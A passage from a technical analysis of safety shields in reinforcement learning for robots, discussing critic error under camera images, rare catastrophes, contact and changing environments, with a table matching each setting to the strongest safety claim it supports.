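The improvement for the first rule is small enough that it could be due to chance. Following that rule is also part of playing well, so the unshielded agent already had a reason to obey it. For the second rule, RECREG cut violations by 86% without lowering the score.

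In three navigation tasks with camera images, RECREG reduced violations by 89% to 96%. But if the reported rates refer to time steps, about 4 to 21 violations remained per episode of 1,000 steps. The shield allowed a risk of 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, far above 1, the highest possible probability. RECREG's safety theorem therefore does not cover these settings, even if the world model is perfect.

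The same question applies to latent safety filters, which compute a worst-case safety margin from a world model's latent code instead of from physical coordinates. This helps when failure is easy to recognise in an image but hard to describe in terms of positions and speeds. The margin can only be right if the code retains whatever causes the failure. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, the format RECREG uses, a hazard covering 3 by 3 pixels makes up 0.2% of the picture, so leaving it out adds little to the error of a model trained mainly to reproduce images. RECREG's world model is also trained to predict costs, which helps it retain such details, but only for hazards that have already caused costs in the data.

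Before training a critic on encoded images, a developer can check whether the encoding contains the information the critic needs. One test is to collect pairs of situations that differ only in the hazard and see whether a simple classifier can tell their encodings apart. If it can't, training the critic better is unlikely to help.

### Rare catastrophes

Suppose a robot's ordinary mistakes each have a cost of 1, and a wreck has a cost of 1,000. If the risk of a wreck is 1 in 100,000 at each step, wrecks add an average of 0.01 to the cost per step. At γ = 0.995, this adds 2 to the discounted total, which is a fifth of the allowance if the limit is 10. There is a 37% chance that no wreck occurs in 100,000 training steps. The critic may then learn nothing about this risk, because it can predict every recorded cost correctly without accounting for wrecks.

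To estimate this risk to within about half its value at 95% confidence, the builder needs roughly 15 wrecks, or 1.5 million steps. A working shield makes wrecks rarer, so the builder needs even more steps. More training on a real machine therefore cannot solve the problem at an acceptable cost.

A common alternative is to assign a cost to a frequent warning sign, such as coming within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. The critic then gets enough data, and the builder can test its predictions. But the guarantee covers only the warning sign. To extend it to wrecks, the builder needs separate evidence that wrecks do not happen without the warning sign.

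### Contact and sudden changes in the outcome

When a robot's foot lands near the edge of a step, a few millimetres can make the difference between a firm foothold and a fall. Suppose the true cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge. A standard neural network is continuous, so its output cannot jump in the same way, and its worst-case error Δ near the edge is at least 0.5. More data can narrow the region where the error is this large but cannot reduce Δ below 0.5.

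A shield can still be safe in such an environment if the critic's cost estimate rises before the robot reaches the edge. The critic then overestimates the cost in a narrow strip of safe ground, which the robot avoids. The one-sided Bellman error can stay small, provided the robot can reach its goal without entering the strip. Contact is therefore another case where a builder should aim for a critic that is pessimistic near the danger rather than uniformly accurate.

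Randomness can make the critic's task easier here. If the foot's landing point varies by about a centimetre, the expected cost rises gradually over a few centimetres, and a network can represent that gradual rise. The training data then have to contain as much variation as the real robot's steps, because a critic trained in a simulator with perfectly precise foot placement would learn the wrong slope.

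Contact matters only if the cost depends on it. Hopper is a one-legged robot that hits the ground with every hop, but PROSH's version of the task assigns a cost to speed, not to falling. The good result in Hopper is therefore little evidence of how accurately a critic can predict falls.

### Environments that change

All the convergence arguments assume a fixed environment, and Brorholt and colleagues state this explicitly. A small change in the environment can cause a large error. Suppose wear or new weather shifts 0.1% of the probability in each transition from harmless next states to dangerous ones. If the critic's values for the harmless and dangerous states differ by 1, the one-sided Bellman error grows by up to about 0.001, which raises the slack by up to about 0.2 at γ = 0.995. If the values differ by the full range of 200, the slack grows by up to about 40.

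Old data can also delay the correction. Suppose a robot has crossed a dry ledge 10,000 times without falling, and then ice raises the risk of a fall to 10%. A shield that counts all crossings equally would estimate the risk at only 0.9% after 1,000 icy crossings and about 100 falls. Its estimate would not reach a 5% limit until the robot had fallen about 1,000 times. A critic that learns from a large store of past transitions has a similar problem.

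Giving more weight to recent data makes the shield react sooner, but it leaves fewer samples for estimating rare risks. If the builder can list the possible conditions, including them in the state or training on all of them is better. For changes the builder cannot list, the monitoring signals described earlier become part of the safety case. An alarm should make the robot stop or hand over to a backup policy that does not depend on the learned critic.

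### The strongest claim for each kind of environment

Real environments usually combine several of the features below, and the safest claim is then the weakest one that applies. Measured results hold only for the tested policy under the tested conditions.

| Feature of the environment | Effect on the critic's error | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, with known transition probabilities | The software can compute a valid upper bound | A proved limit on the probability of failure, during and after training |
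| A few hundred states and unknown probabilities, with a simulator or plentiful data | The error shrinks for every state and action, after up to millions of visits to each | A proved limit at a stated confidence level, once the data are complete |
| Thousands of states, visited unevenly | Accurate on familiar routes, unreliable elsewhere | A measured failure rate; convergence only in the limit of endless learning |
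| Continuous states, with costs that change gradually and a simple way to stop | Small errors are plausible, but experiments on cost do not establish them | A measured limit on the cost of a frozen policy; a theoretical limit only with a certified one-sided error |
| Many hazards in varying arrangements | Unfamiliar arrangements can cause underestimates | A measured average cost over a stated range of arrangements |
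| Camera images or hidden information | The error can persist however much data the agent collects | A measured reduction in violations compared with an unshielded agent |
| Rare catastrophes | The critic can miss the risk completely and still fit all its data | A limit on a more frequent warning sign, with separate evidence linking it to the catastrophe |
| Contact with abrupt outcomes | The largest error stays high near the boundary | A limit based on a certified one-sided error, or a measured failure rate that includes landings near the boundary |
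| Conditions that change after training | Old data keep the estimates wrong | A claim limited to the tested conditions, together with monitoring and a safe way to stop |
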